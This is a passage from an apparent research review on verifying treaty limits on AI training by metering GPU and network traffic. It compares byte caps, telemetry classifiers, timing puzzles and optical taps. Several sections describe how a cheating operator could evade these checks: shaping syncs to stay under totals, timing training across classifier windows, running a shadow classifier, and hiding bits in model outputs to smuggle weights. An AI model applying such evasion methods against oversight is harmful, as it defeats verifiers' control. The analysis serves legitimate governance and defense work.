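Loading a model is a smaller problem, but it can still set off an alarm based on daily totals. A pod that loads Llama 3.1 405B once a day receives an average of 9.4 MB per second, compared with the 13.1 MB per second that Scher and Thiergart's low-communication cheater needs.

The next table compares these cases for 128 GPUs. The first column of figures is for a meter between machines that share a job, or between a pod and its storage. The second is for a meter around everything the job uses.

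| Activity | Meter within the job | Meter around the whole job |
|---|---|---|
| Moving cached context, MiniMax-M2.5 | 119 GB/s | Customers' text |
| Moving cached context, Ring-2.5-1T | 5.3 GB/s | Customers' text |
| Mixture-of-experts inference | About 2,200 GB/s | Customers' text |
| Loading Llama 3.1 405B once a day | 9.4 MB/s on average | None, if the weights are stored inside |
| Ordinary training of Llama 3.1 405B | 131 GB/s each way | Training text, 45 KB/s |
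| Low-communication training | 13.1 MB/s each way | Training text |

Measuring traffic at a boundary around more hardware removes the false alarms from inference, but it also lets the prover hide more training inside. The verifier therefore wants a boundary just large enough to contain one complete inference service, because honest operators will exceed the limit if it is any smaller.

Hardware makers have commercial reasons to build larger pods. On current Nvidia systems, each GPU can send 900 GB per second within a 72-GPU pod but only 50 to 100 GB per second outside it. In *Scaling Inference Prefill with High-Radix Photonic Interconnects*, Madhavan, Carson and colleagues (2026) simulated mixture-of-experts models reading prompts of up to a million tokens. They found that using optical links to join 1,152 GPUs in one pod would more than halve the time needed to read long prompts. The exact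 gain is uncertain because the simulation relies partly on performance figures for a product from Lightmatter, which makes such links. But if operators adopted pods of that size, the largest run that could escape a meter at the pod's edge would be 16 times larger than with the same chips in pods of 72.

*Prefill-as-a-Service* proposes an inference system in which one data center processes long prompts and sends the cached context to another, which generates the answers. A 10,000-GPU site running a hybrid model might send about 1.8 terabits per second this way. If operators adopted the design, even a meter on the link leaving the building would record very heavy inference traffic.

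More detailed records would help with some of these false alarms. With connection records and frequent readings, a verifier could probably distinguish one-way transfers of cached context from the regular two-way exchanges of ordinary training.

Finding low-communication training in the same traffic would be much harder. At the MiniMax-M2.5 rate, eight GPUs send 2 GB of cached context in about a quarter of a second. The Covenant AI participants uploaded that much every 21 minutes. If a prover mixed such updates into the cached context, they would make up about 0.02% of the bytes. Neither the byte total nor the packet pattern would be likely to reveal them. The verifier would have to check the content, for instance by rerunning some of the prompts and comparing the results with the cached context that was sent.

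Images and video are harder to accommodate because they have to reach the customer. A single 5 Mb/s video stream would exceed a 1 Mb/s cap, and two hundred would fill a 1 Gb/s link. A meter would count this traffic wherever it was placed, unless it missed the pod's output altogether. Connection records could show that the data went to many customers, but an operator who wanted to offer video would still need a higher cap, which would leave more room for training.

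## What coarse measurements have detected in experiments

Most of the figures so far are calculations about systems that nobody has built. Lucid Computing planned to have people attack its design on a partner's cluster, but the published experiments are small. The most direct one counted the bytes sent between two machines, and a larger one took readings from the chips.

### Two machines and a byte counter

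Sarbakysh and Moskvin rented two Microsoft Azure cloud nodes, each with two Nvidia A100 chips. A single 100 Gb/s Ethernet link joined the nodes. A small monitoring program on each node read the network counters every 15 seconds and sent the readings to a database.

The experiments included two ordinary training jobs, one fine-tuning Llama 3.1 8B on web text for 400 steps and the other fine-tuning a mixture-of-experts model with 3.7 billion weights. The honest inference workloads served Llama 2 70B, an image generator and a video generator. The experiments also simulated a cheater who trained Llama 3.1 8B with DiLoCo and synchronized the nodes only once every 500 steps.

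| Workload | Traffic between the nodes |
|---|---|
| Ordinary training, both models | 2 to 3 GB/s on average |
| DiLoCo | Almost nothing, with spikes of 150 to 200 MB/s |
| Generating images | Bursts of about 700 KB/s |
| Generating short videos | Less than images, with longer gaps between bursts |
| Generating text | About 10 KB/s |

Based on these results, they proposed one alarm at 1 MB per second and another at 2 GB per hour. All the training jobs exceeded the first alarm, and all the inference jobs stayed below it once their models had loaded. DiLoCo cut the total traffic from over 10 TB to about 100 GB, but sending even that much without triggering the second alarm would take about 50 hours.

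Part of that hundredfold drop came from a change in how the software split the model's weights, rather than from synchronizing less often. In the ordinary run, it split the weights among all four chips, so the nodes exchanged weights as well as gradients in every step. In the DiLoCo run, it split them only within each node. Plain data parallelism would have produced less traffic than the ordinary run, but still far more than either alarm's threshold.

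The experiment confirms that the gap between training and inference exists on real hardware. It is weaker evidence for the two thresholds, because Sarbakysh and Moskvin chose them by looking at graphs of the same runs. They had no separate honest workloads on which to count false alarms.

The honest workloads were also light. The text service received one request every two seconds and answered each with about 500 words. The researchers estimate that a busy 72-GPU node would send 1.4 MB per second, which is enough to set off the first alarm. The image generator also handled one request every two seconds. If it had kept up its peak rate of 700 KB per second for an hour, it would have sent 2.5 GB and set off the second alarm. Twice as many requests might have set off both alarms.

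Llama 2 70B fit on a single node, so the link carried none of the heavy internal traffic that arises when a model is split across nodes. Sarbakysh and Moskvin acknowledge that production services often use dozens of GPUs on many nodes, and that frontier companies may have workloads that don't fit the pattern. They also left out the experimental jobs that use a good deal of an AI company's computing time. Their program monitored only the main network card and the connections inside each node, but a complete monitor would have to cover every network card and the separate management network. They describe their DiLoCo test as a naive attempt at evasion and don't know whether a dangerous training run could work with much less traffic.

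### Why a total can catch what a rate misses

The cheater in this experiment did not try to avoid setting off the alarms. What a more careful cheater could do depends on how each alarm works.

A prover can get past a rate alarm by sending data between readings, but not past an alarm on the total. The link between these two nodes can carry 12.5 GB per second, so a 16 GB exchange would take 1.3 seconds at full speed and fit between two readings 15 seconds apart. But the network card keeps a running total of the bytes it has sent, so the next reading would be 16 GB higher.

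How the verifier divides up time still matters a little. If the hourly alarm resets on the hour, a prover can send 2 GB just before the reset and another 2 GB just after it. A rolling 60-minute total would prevent this. Either way, the prover can't send more than about 48 GB a day without setting off the alarm.

Two nodes training a model with 8 billion weights must each send 16 GB to synchronize. At 2 GB per hour, they can do this once every eight hours. Spread evenly, the transfer runs at 556 KB per second, so it wouldn't set off the 1 MB per second alarm either.

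How much an eight-hour interval hurts the prover depends on the node's speed. Nvidia rates the A100 at 312 trillion FLOP per second at 16-bit precision. At 40% of that speed, a node with two A100s can process about 150 million tokens of training text in eight hours. At 300,000 tokens per step, that is 500 steps, the same interval Sarbakysh and Moskvin used in their DiLoCo test. A patient prover could therefore have run DiLoCo on these nodes at nearly full speed without setting off either alarm. The updates would have arrived a full round late, which would probably have harmed the model somewhat.

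The 72-GPU rack in Lucid Computing's design is more than 1,000 times as fast. In eight hours it could process over 170 billion tokens, which is more than 170,000 steps between synchronizations even at 1 million tokens per step. The copies would probably drift too far apart for combining them to help much. An alarm that hardly restricts slow nodes would therefore make cooperation between fast ones almost pointless, at least for a model of this size. A verifier would have to set the limit in proportion to each pod's computing power.

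Compression makes the alarm less effective in every case. If the prover compressed each exchange a hundredfold, as Scher and Thiergart assume, it would need to send only 160 MB per exchange, and the nodes could synchronize every five minutes. Sarbakysh and Moskvin didn't test compressed updates.

### Readings from the chips

A byte counter on the link can't detect training that stays inside a pod, however the verifier sets the alarm. Measurements of the chips might. Rahman and Tajdari (2026), in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, tested whether nine of the readings that Nvidia's GPUs already report are enough to recognize training. They took each reading once a second:

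- how busy the processor and the memory were, and how much memory was in use
- power draw and temperature
- the clock speeds of the processor and the memory
- the data sent and received over PCIe, the connection between a GPU and the rest of its server

The researchers recorded 1,404 runs on nine models of GPU. Of these, 867 were training runs, including 421 that they had disguised as something else. Another 352 were inference, and 185 were other work such as cryptocurrency mining, video processing and scientific simulation. They cut the recordings into 30-second windows and calculated 166 statistics for each, such as average power draw and how regularly it rose and fell. They then trained a random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees, to label each window as training or not.

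The classifier was right 98.2% of the time on runs it had not been trained on. It recognized 98.9% of the training windows and wrongly flagged 3.06% of the others as training.

These results provide little evidence about byte counts on network links, because only the two PCIe readings measure the movement of data and every experiment ran on a single machine with at most eight GPUs. In larger clusters, data going to another server often crosses PCIe on its way to the network card, so the PCIe readings might pick up some network traffic there, but Rahman and Tajdari didn't test this.

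None of the classifier's nine readings measures the NVLink traffic that large training runs produce when GPUs in the same server exchange weights and gradients, and neither do the statistics that Rahman and Tajdari describe. They list NVLink throughput among the signals that a better monitor could add. They also write that the classifier learned to recognize this traffic, but it could have done so only through indirect signs, such as the lower power use of a GPU that is waiting for data. Their success with multi-GPU training is therefore not evidence that network measurements would work equally well.

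It suggests that a verifier could check for training inside a pod without inspecting packets. A power reading once a second is about as coarse as a byte count, and it reveals nothing directly about the text or weights.

### What 3% means for 10,000 machines

Even a false-positive rate of 3.06% would produce many false alarms, because a verifier would apply the test repeatedly. If the classifier judged 10,000 machines every 30 seconds, and all of them were doing honest work, it would wrongly flag about 306 machines in each round. Over the 2,880 rounds in a day, that adds up to about 880,000 false alarms.

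If ten more machines were secretly training, the classifier would probably flag all ten along with the 306 honest machines, so only about 3% of the alarms in each round would be correct. The 98.2% accuracy doesn't reflect this problem because more than half of the test windows came from training runs.

The obvious remedy is to wait for several alarms in a row. If each mistake were independent of the last, the number of false alarms would fall very quickly:

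| Consecutive alarms required | False alarms per day among 10,000 honest machines |
|---|---|
| 1 | 880,000 |
| 2 | 27,000 |
| 3 | 825 |
| 4 | 25 |
| 5 | Fewer than 1 |

Five windows take only two and a half minutes, and the classifier would still catch an undisguised training run almost immediately.

But the mistakes are unlikely to be independent. If a program that isn't training looks like training in one window, it will probably look like training in the next too. In the worst case, the classifier would be wrong about the same 306 machines all day, and waiting for more alarms wouldn't clear any of them.

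Rahman and Tajdari's results point toward this worse case. Accuracy rose only from 98.15% with five-second windows to between 98.2% and 99.0% with windows of 15 seconds to two minutes. Longer recordings should have nearly eliminated the mistakes if they were mostly random noise. Rahman and Tajdari also tested 286 kinds of honest GPU work, mainly inference, and found that 35% had a ratio of arithmetic to memory use within the range typical of training. Some of these jobs, such as reading long prompts, could keep a machine busy all day.

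The runs lasted less than three minutes on average, so this experiment can't establish how many false alarms would remain after combining an hour of readings. The recordings also didn't include inference servers handling many users at once, as most compliant machines in a data center would be.

The verifier may need to investigate each persistent mistake only once. The classifier made almost no mistakes on undisguised work when tested on a GPU model missing from its training data, probably because that data included most of the same programs running on other GPUs. If a program kept setting off alarms, its operator could explain what it was, and the verifier could add recordings of it to the training data. The operator would have to reveal something about the program, and the verifier would have to make sure that the new example didn't cause the classifier to miss real training.

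The classifier gives a probability, so the verifier could also require a higher one before raising an alarm. That would reduce false alarms but let more disguised training through.

### Disguised training

Over five rounds, Rahman and Tajdari designed disguises and retrained the classifier to detect them. A version trained only on undisguised work often failed badly. For example, it never detected training that continually adjusted GPU utilization to hold it at a chosen level.

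After training on examples of a disguise, the classifier detected that disguise every time. A verifier can't count on having such examples, so the more useful test was to retrain the classifier on all but one family of disguises and then try it on the omitted family. In these tests, it detected disguises designed without knowledge of how it worked 95.2% of the time on average. The hardest of these to detect was training that kept the GPU mostly idle, which it detected 59% of the time.

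Disguises that used several GPUs were the easiest to detect. Rahman and Tajdari tried mixing training with inference and making different GPUs train at different times, but the classifier detected at least 99.6% of this training. They conclude that defenders have the advantage where it matters most, since training a frontier model requires many chips. That seems reasonable for one server, but they tried only four multi-GPU strategies, none of which spanned several servers.

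In the last round, Rahman and Tajdari let the evader study the classifier. One trick was to train for four seconds across the boundary between two five-second windows, so that training took up less than half of each window. Another was to run a copy of the classifier alongside the training and switch to innocent work whenever the copy began to detect training. These tricks escaped detection up to 94% of the time. After Rahman and Tajdari retrained the classifier on everything except the disguise being tested, it detected 87% of disguised full fine-tuning but only 43% of disguised LoRA. LoRA is also one of the methods that a byte counter is most likely to miss.

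Rahman and Tajdari call this "a disaster scenario for governance", comparable to a developer infiltrating the regulator and stealing the classifier. A reply on the forum LessWrong, *whitebox evasion is the baseline for gpu workload*, disagrees, arguing that rival states would accept a classifier only if both could inspect it, so the prover would have it from the start.

If that is right, even 43% may be too high. The detection rates of 43% and 87% come from a classifier retrained after the evader had studied the previous version. A prover with a right to inspect every new version would be closer to the evader who escaped detection up to 94% of the time.

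The reply proposes publishing the algorithm but keeping the measurement times secret. This would help against the first trick, because the prover wouldn't know when the windows began. It would probably help less against the second, because the prover could run its copy on every possible window.

Disguises slow training down. With the four-second trick, the GPU trains for 40% of the time, so a run takes two and a half times as long. That might deter a company, but as the reply points out, it wouldn't stop someone willing to pay and wait. The bandwidth caps discussed earlier are meant to slow training by a factor of 100 or more.

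Evaders also have trouble hiding their use of electricity. Training on a piece of text takes about three times as much computation as reading it during inference, and an evader can spread that work out but can't avoid it. Some of the disguises also made the server's CPU work hard. Rahman and Tajdari connected one desktop computer to a smart plug and compared its total power use with the GPU's own power reading. The rest of the computer, which the GPU's reading doesn't cover, used 68 to 80 watts during honest work on AI or scientific computing, but 180 to 230 watts during four kinds of disguised training. A cheap meter at the wall could therefore expose a disguise designed to evade detection through the GPU's readings, although an evader who knew about the meter might design a different disguise.

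Rahman and Tajdari wrote all their disguises in PyTorch, a standard programming framework. They didn't test an evader who writes custom programs for the GPU, as a state or a leading AI company could. Their results also assume that nobody can falsify the readings.

### When the verifier can't trust the machine

In *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance*, Monfared, Ganji and colleagues (2026) looked for signals that would still be reliable without that assumption. In their hardest case, the prover may have altered both the server and the GPU, so the verifier can't trust anything the machine reports about itself. Instead, the verifier sends the GPU a puzzle and times the answer, which should come late if the GPU is busy with other work.

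The experiments tested three kinds of computing puzzle. One requires searching through many possible answers, another is a chain of calculations that must be done in order, and the third uses the matrix multiplications that dominate AI work. For each puzzle, the experiments compared an otherwise idle GPU with one that was also running a language model.

| Puzzle and GPU | Average time when otherwise idle | While running a model with 1.1 billion weights | While running a model with 7 billion weights |
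|---|---|---|---|
| Search, Nvidia T4 | 19.0 s | 33.3 s | 51.6 s |
| Chain of calculations, T4 | 5.1 s | 6.9 s | 9.3 s |
| Matrix multiplication, H100 | 2.3 s | 3.0 s | 3.8 s |

The averages are well separated, but the verifier learns very little from one answer to a search puzzle because finding a solution is partly luck. Given the spread that Monfared and colleagues report, an idle GPU would take longer than 33 seconds on about one puzzle in six. The verifier would have to average many answers, and each would use computing time and electricity. The chain of calculations takes a much more predictable time, but a larger model doesn't always delay it more. A Llama 2 model that filled 12 GB of memory slowed the chain less than the 1.1-billion-weight model, which filled 2 GB, because the two models relied on different parts of the chip.

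In the fourth test, the verifier fills 60 GB of an H100's memory with random data. At unpredictable times, it asks for a calculation that has to read the data in a random order. If the prover has moved the data to the server's slower memory to make room for something else, the answer arrives more than 350 milliseconds late. When Monfared and colleagues ran a model that needed 48 GB, it didn't fit in the chip's 96 GB alongside the data, and the delay revealed this. The test uses little power and hardly slows other work, but it takes up most of the chip's memory.

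All the competing work in these tests was inference, so the tests can show that a GPU is busy or that its memory is full, but not that it is training. A verifier could use them to check a claim that certain chips are idle. The memory test might also help prevent training, which takes several times as much memory as running a model. A verifier could fill the memory that an honest service doesn't need, leaving no room for gradients. Monfared and colleagues didn't try this.

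A prover might also have a different GPU answer the puzzles. Monfared and colleagues try to rule out answers from other types of GPU by checking for tiny rounding differences, but they accept that an identical chip could still answer. In a data center with thousands of identical chips, a prover could keep a few idle to do this. The verifier would have to send puzzles to all the chips at once so that none was free to answer for another.

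Monfared and colleagues set no threshold for deciding whether a chip is busy and give no rates of false alarms or missed cases. They describe the measurements as indicators rather than proofs.

### How much would finer network records add?

None of these experiments shows whether a verifier would catch more by recording traffic in greater detail. Testing this would require comparing totals, one-second readings and packet records from the same training and inference runs. No published study appears to have done this in a data center.

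Some related work covers parts of the question. *FLARE* (2025) describes an attack that identifies the type of neural network that devices are training together over a wireless connection. The attack combines broad traffic statistics with detailed patterns of packet sizes from the same recordings. But the devices are always training, so the attack doesn't have to tell training from inference. In the experiment on encrypted conversations described earlier, Pouryousef and colleagues found that total volume was much less informative than bursts, but they studied only inference.

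Connection records are a promising option between byte counts and detailed traffic analysis. *LLMPrism* (2025) describes a tool that helps operators of shared training platforms find performance problems without looking inside customers' programs. The tool takes about a minute of connection records and puts any two GPUs that exchange data into the same group. Because GPUs in a training job communicate only with one another, each group should correspond to one job, and its size would give a verifier a rough idea of how large the job is.

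However, the tool was built for platforms where customers train models and have no reason to hide it. An inference service spread over several servers would form a group in the same way. Two secret training jobs that exchanged a little meaningless data would appear as one job, and a job that passed its updates through a shared storage server might be merged with everything else that used the server.

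A verifier might need to separate the traffic of jobs that share a cluster. *SAKURAONE* (2026) gives an example from a cluster that one organization uses to develop language models. During one job, the traffic between a pod's machines and its network switches varied from 255 to 627 GB per second within a few seconds, partly because another job was using the same pod. The switches counted all the traffic together, so the researchers couldn't attribute it to either job.

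This matters after an alarm, when the verifier has to work out which job caused the traffic and whether the operator's explanation is true. It doesn't affect checks of a cap on the whole pod, which depend only on the total.

Without a direct comparison, the false-alarm rate of a byte counter is also unknown. A verifier who checked hourly totals from 10,000 pods would make 240,000 checks a day, so keeping the expected number of false alarms to one a day would require a false-alarm rate of at most one in 240,000. Even an honest trial with no false alarms would have to cover about 720,000 pod-hours to support that rate with 95% confidence. With 100 pods, that would take 300 days.

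The comparison would be much easier to start. Adding up the packets in each second or hour of a full packet record gives the readings a simpler monitor would have taken. Researchers could therefore record a few hundred training and inference runs once, including runs by people trying to avoid detection, and test every level of detail on the same data. Even the two-node cluster would be enough for a first attempt.

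## Tampering, confidentiality and cost at each level of detail

The experiments so far used readings that nobody had falsified. A government training a model in secret would have a strong motive to falsify them, and even a government that kept its promises would worry about what its rivals could learn from them. Supporters of byte counts think a total is hard to disguise and reveals little.

### Filler traffic

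A prover can disguise its traffic by adding meaningless bytes, but this doesn't help it stay under a byte limit. Suppose the two pods in the DiLoCo example need to exchange 16 GB an hour and the limit is 2 GB. Adding bytes would put them further over the limit, and they can't send less without changing how they train.

Filler works much better against a verifier who looks for patterns. The pods could encrypt everything and send equal-sized packets at a steady 10 MB per second all day, using random data whenever they had no update to send. The packet record would then look the same whether or not they were training. At that rate, an update that could have arrived in 100 seconds would take about 27 minutes, but the pods could keep training in the meantime. Steady traffic between pods that serve different customers would still look odd.

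A byte limit loses this advantage if the prover switches to a method that needs fewer bytes, such as the compressed and infrequent synchronization described earlier. The prover could also get around the limit with reinforcement learning. *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?* describes a developer that generates text on the 95% of its computing power that is under verification and calculates the weight updates on the other 5% in secret data centers.

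A prover can also use filler before the limit is set, to make it higher. Sarbakysh and Moskvin's proposed protocol lets the prover request a higher limit. A service that wraps each token in 250 bytes of formatting seems to need 125 times as much bandwidth as one that sends two bytes per token. If the verifier sets the limit by observing the first kind of service, the prover can later strip out the formatting and use the spare bandwidth for training, and can free up even more by turning customers away. The verifier would do better to base the limit on the smallest amount of data the service could reasonably send.

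### Who controls the meter

The advantage over filler is lost if the prover can change the reading. Sarbakysh and Moskvin's meter is a program on the prover's own computers, and they call it "trivially spoofable". An average developer could make it report false numbers with little effort. They accepted this weakness because they wanted a meter that companies could easily adopt to build confidence within a single country.

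A stronger version would use hardware attestation, in which a security chip in the server signs a statement of which program is running. The verifier could then detect a modified program, but only if it trusted the chip, and two rival states may struggle to find a chip they both trust. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* cites a 2026 survey of ways to check how chips are designed and made, which concluded that no single technique is enough against a highly capable attacker. Attestation also can't reveal a cable that the program doesn't monitor.

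The limit could also run on a network processor, as it does in Amodo's prototype. This small computer on the network card handles packets before they reach the server's main processor. NVIDIA says the network processor in its BlueField Astra design, announced at the CES trade show in 2026, controls everything that enters or leaves a compute node over the network, which makes it a convenient place for a limiter. However, NVIDIA presents the design as a way for cloud companies to extend their own control over the network, and under a treaty a cloud company could be the prover. Anyone who can install software on the processor can raise the limit, so the verifier would need some way to lock it.

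Lucid Computing suggests putting two devices in series on the same link, one built by each side. If both enforce the same cap, data can't travel faster than the stricter device allows, so the prover gains nothing by tampering with its own. Two counters on one link would work similarly, since if they disagreed, at least one would be wrong.

This arrangement suits a cap particularly well because a device that only slows traffic doesn't have to report to anyone. But either side could interrupt the service by switching off its device, and the verifier's device could send signals to someone outside by slightly changing the timing of packets. The prover would probably want its own device on the outer side, to even out the timing before the packets left the building.

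An optical tap starts with a passive splitter, a piece of glass that diverts part of the light in a fiber into a second fiber. The splitter runs no software, so neither side can reprogram it. In the *Fingerprinting* design, the verifier's processor hashes the traffic, and another splitter gives the prover a copy of every bit that the processor sends to the verifier. The hashes then pass through a prover-controlled timing device that stops the processor from signaling by sending some hashes early or late. The verifier can tap the device's output to check that it hasn't altered the hashes.

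Cankaya applies the same idea to a whole verification system. The powerful computers that rerun workloads are separate from the small devices that hash data, compare results and control what information gets out. These small devices can be simple enough to inspect closely, and each side needs to trust only its own devices.

Splitting the light leaves less for the receiving equipment, and nacicankaya lists how much the fast links between chips can spare as an open question. Passive splitters don't work on copper cables, which connect machines over short distances inside a rack. A tap on copper has to read the signal, convert it to digital data and send it on, which delays it by at least 60 billionths of a second. Alternatively, the network switch's manufacturer could build in a way to copy the data. nacicankaya expects either approach to take at least a year to reach production.

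A tap can only record traffic, so a verifier who wanted to enforce a cap would also need a device in the path of the data.

### Finding every link

Traffic must not be able to bypass any of these devices. If one cable is omitted, a byte count may be no better than a packet record. Every path that matters needs at least one tap, as nacicankaya points out, and a second tap on the same path can reveal traffic that has taken an unexpected route. Some data centers send storage and management traffic through the same switches, which makes the paths harder to separate. Checking where a physical cable runs is easier than relying on the addresses in packet headers, because software can change those.

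Measuring at the building's edge is much simpler than measuring inside, because a building may have only a few fibers leaving it, while a large data center can have more than 10,000 internal links. To monitor each pod instead, Lucid Computing would have inspectors open the GPU machines at least once to look for undeclared network parts, especially wireless ones. It would also use cameras, locked enclosures and random visits, and block wireless signals. The *Fingerprinting* paper warns that equipment might also send data through power lines or temperature changes, but leaves such channels to other research.

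A lower cap needs better physical security. Scher and Thiergart worried about a hidden 500 Mb/s transmitter, which could send 500 times as much data as their 1 Mb/s cap allows a pod to send, but only half as much as Lucid Computing's 1 Gb/s cap allows. The 1 Mb/s cap is much better at slowing training, but a single undiscovered link would weaken it much more.

The prover and an outsider could also hide messages inside permitted traffic. A byte limit covers these messages because they count toward it, but a verifier who relies on hashed content has to look for them. The *Fingerprinting* paper estimates that a prover could hide about 0.1 bits in each token of a model's answers, since small rounding differences make it hard to tell exactly what the model should have written. Across 200,000 GPUs, each generating 2,000 tokens per second, that comes to 40 Mb/s, enough to send out a 1 TB model in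 under three days.

This gap is serious if the aim is to stop a secretly trained model from leaving the building. It would be much less useful for synchronizing pods during training, because a pod of 72 GPUs could send only about 14 kilobits of hidden data per second. At that rate, a 2 GB update would take almost two weeks. The paper proposes closing most of the gap by making the model's calculations exactly reproducible.

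### Detectors that both sides can inspect

Both governments would want to examine any device in a data center, whatever it measured. The prover would need to check that the device didn't copy secrets or raise alarms on demand, and the verifier would want to know that it didn't ignore certain traffic. Lucid Computing therefore proposes that all parties agree on how to configure its routers, and that manufacturers build them from ordinary commercial parts or open designs.

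The verifier loses little by publishing a fixed limit. A prover who knows the cap is 1 Mb/s can use all of it, but the estimates of how much the cap slows training are already based on full use. Much the same is true of an hourly total. Publication would matter more for an alarm that checks the speed only at certain moments.

A trained classifier is more vulnerable, because it will misclassify some kinds of training. A prover with a copy of the classifier can search for these on its own machines, and the ones it finds won't necessarily be slow. Detection fell sharply when Rahman and Tajdari let the evader study their classifier, and a treaty might give every prover that opportunity.

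Reading the classifier's code would not fully reassure either side, because both could examine every decision tree and still not know how it would classify a program neither had tried. They would also have to repeat the examination each time the classifier was retrained. The verifier could try to keep the classifier secret, but then the prover would have to accept accusations based on a classifier it couldn't check.

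Byte counts are also easier to agree on in a dispute. Two accurate counters on the same link give the same total, and anyone can see whether it is above the limit. A classifier gives a probability that the traffic came from training, and an accused operator could answer, perhaps truthfully, that its program only resembles training. The operator could offer an innocent explanation for a high byte count too, but the two governments would still agree on how much data had crossed the link.

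A fixed limit can be transparent but badly chosen, so that it stops honest work or permits a great deal of training. If training methods improve, the parties have to negotiate a new number, and the prover may have little reason to agree to it. A treaty could avoid some of these arguments by including the formula for the limit, with inputs such as the speed of the pod and the best compression that researchers have demonstrated.

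Random checks on hashed content can also survive inspection, because the only secret is which records the verifier will choose. The *Fingerprinting* design uses a similar method for the random numbers its gateway writes into packet headers. Each side commits to a number before seeing the other's, and the gateway combines the two, so neither side can use the result to send hidden messages.

So a verifier might use a classifier to decide where to look, but base any accusation on a byte limit or a content check. A prover who evaded the classifier would still have to get past the byte limit or content check.

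### What each record reveals

Every device on a link receives the whole signal, even if it only counts bytes. What the verifier learns depends on what the device sends out. A device that enforces a cap doesn't have to send anything, and one that triggers an alarm based on the hourly total could send a single yes or no.

Detailed byte counts can reveal commercially sensitive information. A rival who knew how many bytes the 256-GPU unit from the first section was sending, and how many bytes its service used per token, could work out how many tokens it was producing. Daily counts would show when customers were busy and how fast the business was growing. If the counter also covered the loading of a new model, an incoming transfer of 810 GB would suggest that the model had 405 billion weights at two bytes each.

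An honest company could hide most of this by adding filler traffic to keep the link at a constant rate below the cap. The verifier could still confirm from byte counts that the company had stayed within the limit. But the filler would undermine packet-level analysis, which depends on the patterns that filler hides. A company protecting its business information from packet analysis would therefore have to behave much like one concealing a training run.

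Packet records reveal more. Pouryousef and colleagues inferred the type of a request from the encrypted answer. They were right 37% of the time using the answer's total size and 55% of the time using timing, compared with 17% for guessing. Their classifier also distinguished two models that had the same base but were trained differently afterwards. A rival with such records might notice that a company had switched model versions before it announced the change.

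Recording addresses along with each packet's size, time and direction would make it easier to separate individual conversations on a busy link, but the addresses could also identify customers. A verifier that left out addresses would reveal less about who the customers were but would probably make more mistakes.

Hashes disclose very little about content, and even when the verifier checks a sample, it sees only the result. However, the number and timing of the hashes can show how much traffic crossed the link. If a message is short and predictable, the verifier could also hash some guesses and look for a match. Hashing a secret random number with each message would prevent this, as long as the prover stored the number for later checks.

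The greater risk is the data the prover has to keep. The *Fingerprinting* design requires it to store all the data it hashes for as long as the agreement lets the verifier request it. At 96 MB per second, the 256-GPU unit would add about 8 TB a day, including many customers' conversations. Thieves would have more to steal, and privacy laws might require the company to delete some of the data. According to *There is no need for mutually trusted chips*, a post on the forum LessWrong, a verification system should not make the facility it monitors less secure. A system that relies on long-term storage would have to protect the stored data as carefully as the models themselves.

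### What each level costs

The available cost estimates cover different things, so they are hard to compare directly.

| Approach | Estimate | Main costs left out |
|---|---|---|
| Byte meter in software | A couple of person-weeks | Protection against false readings |
| Taps on links to the outside | Under 0.01% of the data center's upfront cost | Storage, inspections and rerunning samples |
| Taps on internal links | About 0.2% to 1.5% of the upfront cost | The same, although the taps would only sample the traffic |
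| Demonstration of the gateway | A small team of engineers for a few months, plus parts | Security testing and production |
| Pods with caps and random routing | None published | Physical security and lost flexibility |

The first estimate is Sarbakysh and Moskvin's, the next two are nacicankaya's, and the fourth is from the *Fingerprinting* paper. For a data center that cost $10 billion, outside taps would cost less than $1 million, and internal taps would cost between $20 million and $150 million, or 0.2% to 1.5% of the total. nacicankaya considers anything under 5% acceptable and under 1% ideal, so cost alone is a weak reason to prefer byte counts at the building's edge.

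Inside the building, the amount of data does make a large difference. A fast internal link carries 400 Gb/s, or about 32 million packets per second if each packet holds 1,500 bytes. Recording the size, time and direction of each packet in 16 bytes would produce about 45 TB a day for a single link. An eight-byte counter read every second would produce less than 1 MB a day. Someone would also have to build the finer instruments, and Sarbakysh and Moskvin found that even millisecond-scale traffic monitoring would have been a substantial project.

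Hashing an internal link is expensive too. Amodo Design's *Network Traffic Hashing* reports that, in tests, a server with 32 processor cores could keep up with one 400 Gb/s link if the packets were at least 1,500 bytes long. A data center that hashed traffic this way would need such a server on every link. NVIDIA's BlueField-3 network processor was much smaller but reached only about 162 Gb/s. Network processors may therefore be good enough to limit traffic but too slow to hash it. Amodo Design concluded that a system with more than 10,000 links would probably need purpose-built hardware.

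The choice of hash also affects the cost. The fastest algorithms in those tests rely on a secret key. If only the verifier has the key, the prover can't check that the device is sending nothing but hashes. If the prover has it too, the prover might be able to construct false data that matches a genuine hash. A design that both sides can check probably needs an algorithm without a secret key, and the one Amodo Design tested kept up only when packets were 9,000 bytes. nacicankaya expects reprogrammable chips could hash traffic on 800 Gb/s links with a secure algorithm, but Amodo Design hasn't tested that yet.

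A complete content check also needs computers to rerun the samples and a secure place to keep them. Lucid Computing argues that its own design is easier to deploy because developers would not have to make their models' calculations exactly reproducible or agree on who could handle their weights and customers' data. The company has an interest in this comparison, and some of the difficulty of content checks may be temporary. The *Fingerprinting* paper notes that DeepSeek has published software that makes a large commercial model's output reproducible, supposedly with little loss of speed.

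A cap's main drawback for an honest company may be that it restricts how the company works. Lucid Computing says its most burdensome requirement is that pods do nothing except inference. Engineers would find it much harder to debug a program on the pod, install new software or connect directly to a database. Random routing could also slow the service when demand is high, because the router might send a request to a busy pod. Lucid Computing suggests letting an overloaded pod refuse new requests for perhaps ten seconds, but only a limited number of pods could do this at once, or a cheater could use the rule to direct traffic.

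Updating a model would take longer as well. Lucid Computing estimates that a current frontier model fills 6 TB, and copying it onto a pod through a 1 Gb/s link would take more than 13 hours. The pod could probably keep serving the old model while loading the new one into spare memory, so the company might not lose much revenue. But if it discovered a dangerous fault, it would have to wait more than half a day for a complete replacement or take the service offline. Under a 1 Mb/s cap, the same transfer would take a year and a half, and the verifier would have to guard any faster route for loading models as closely as the capped link.
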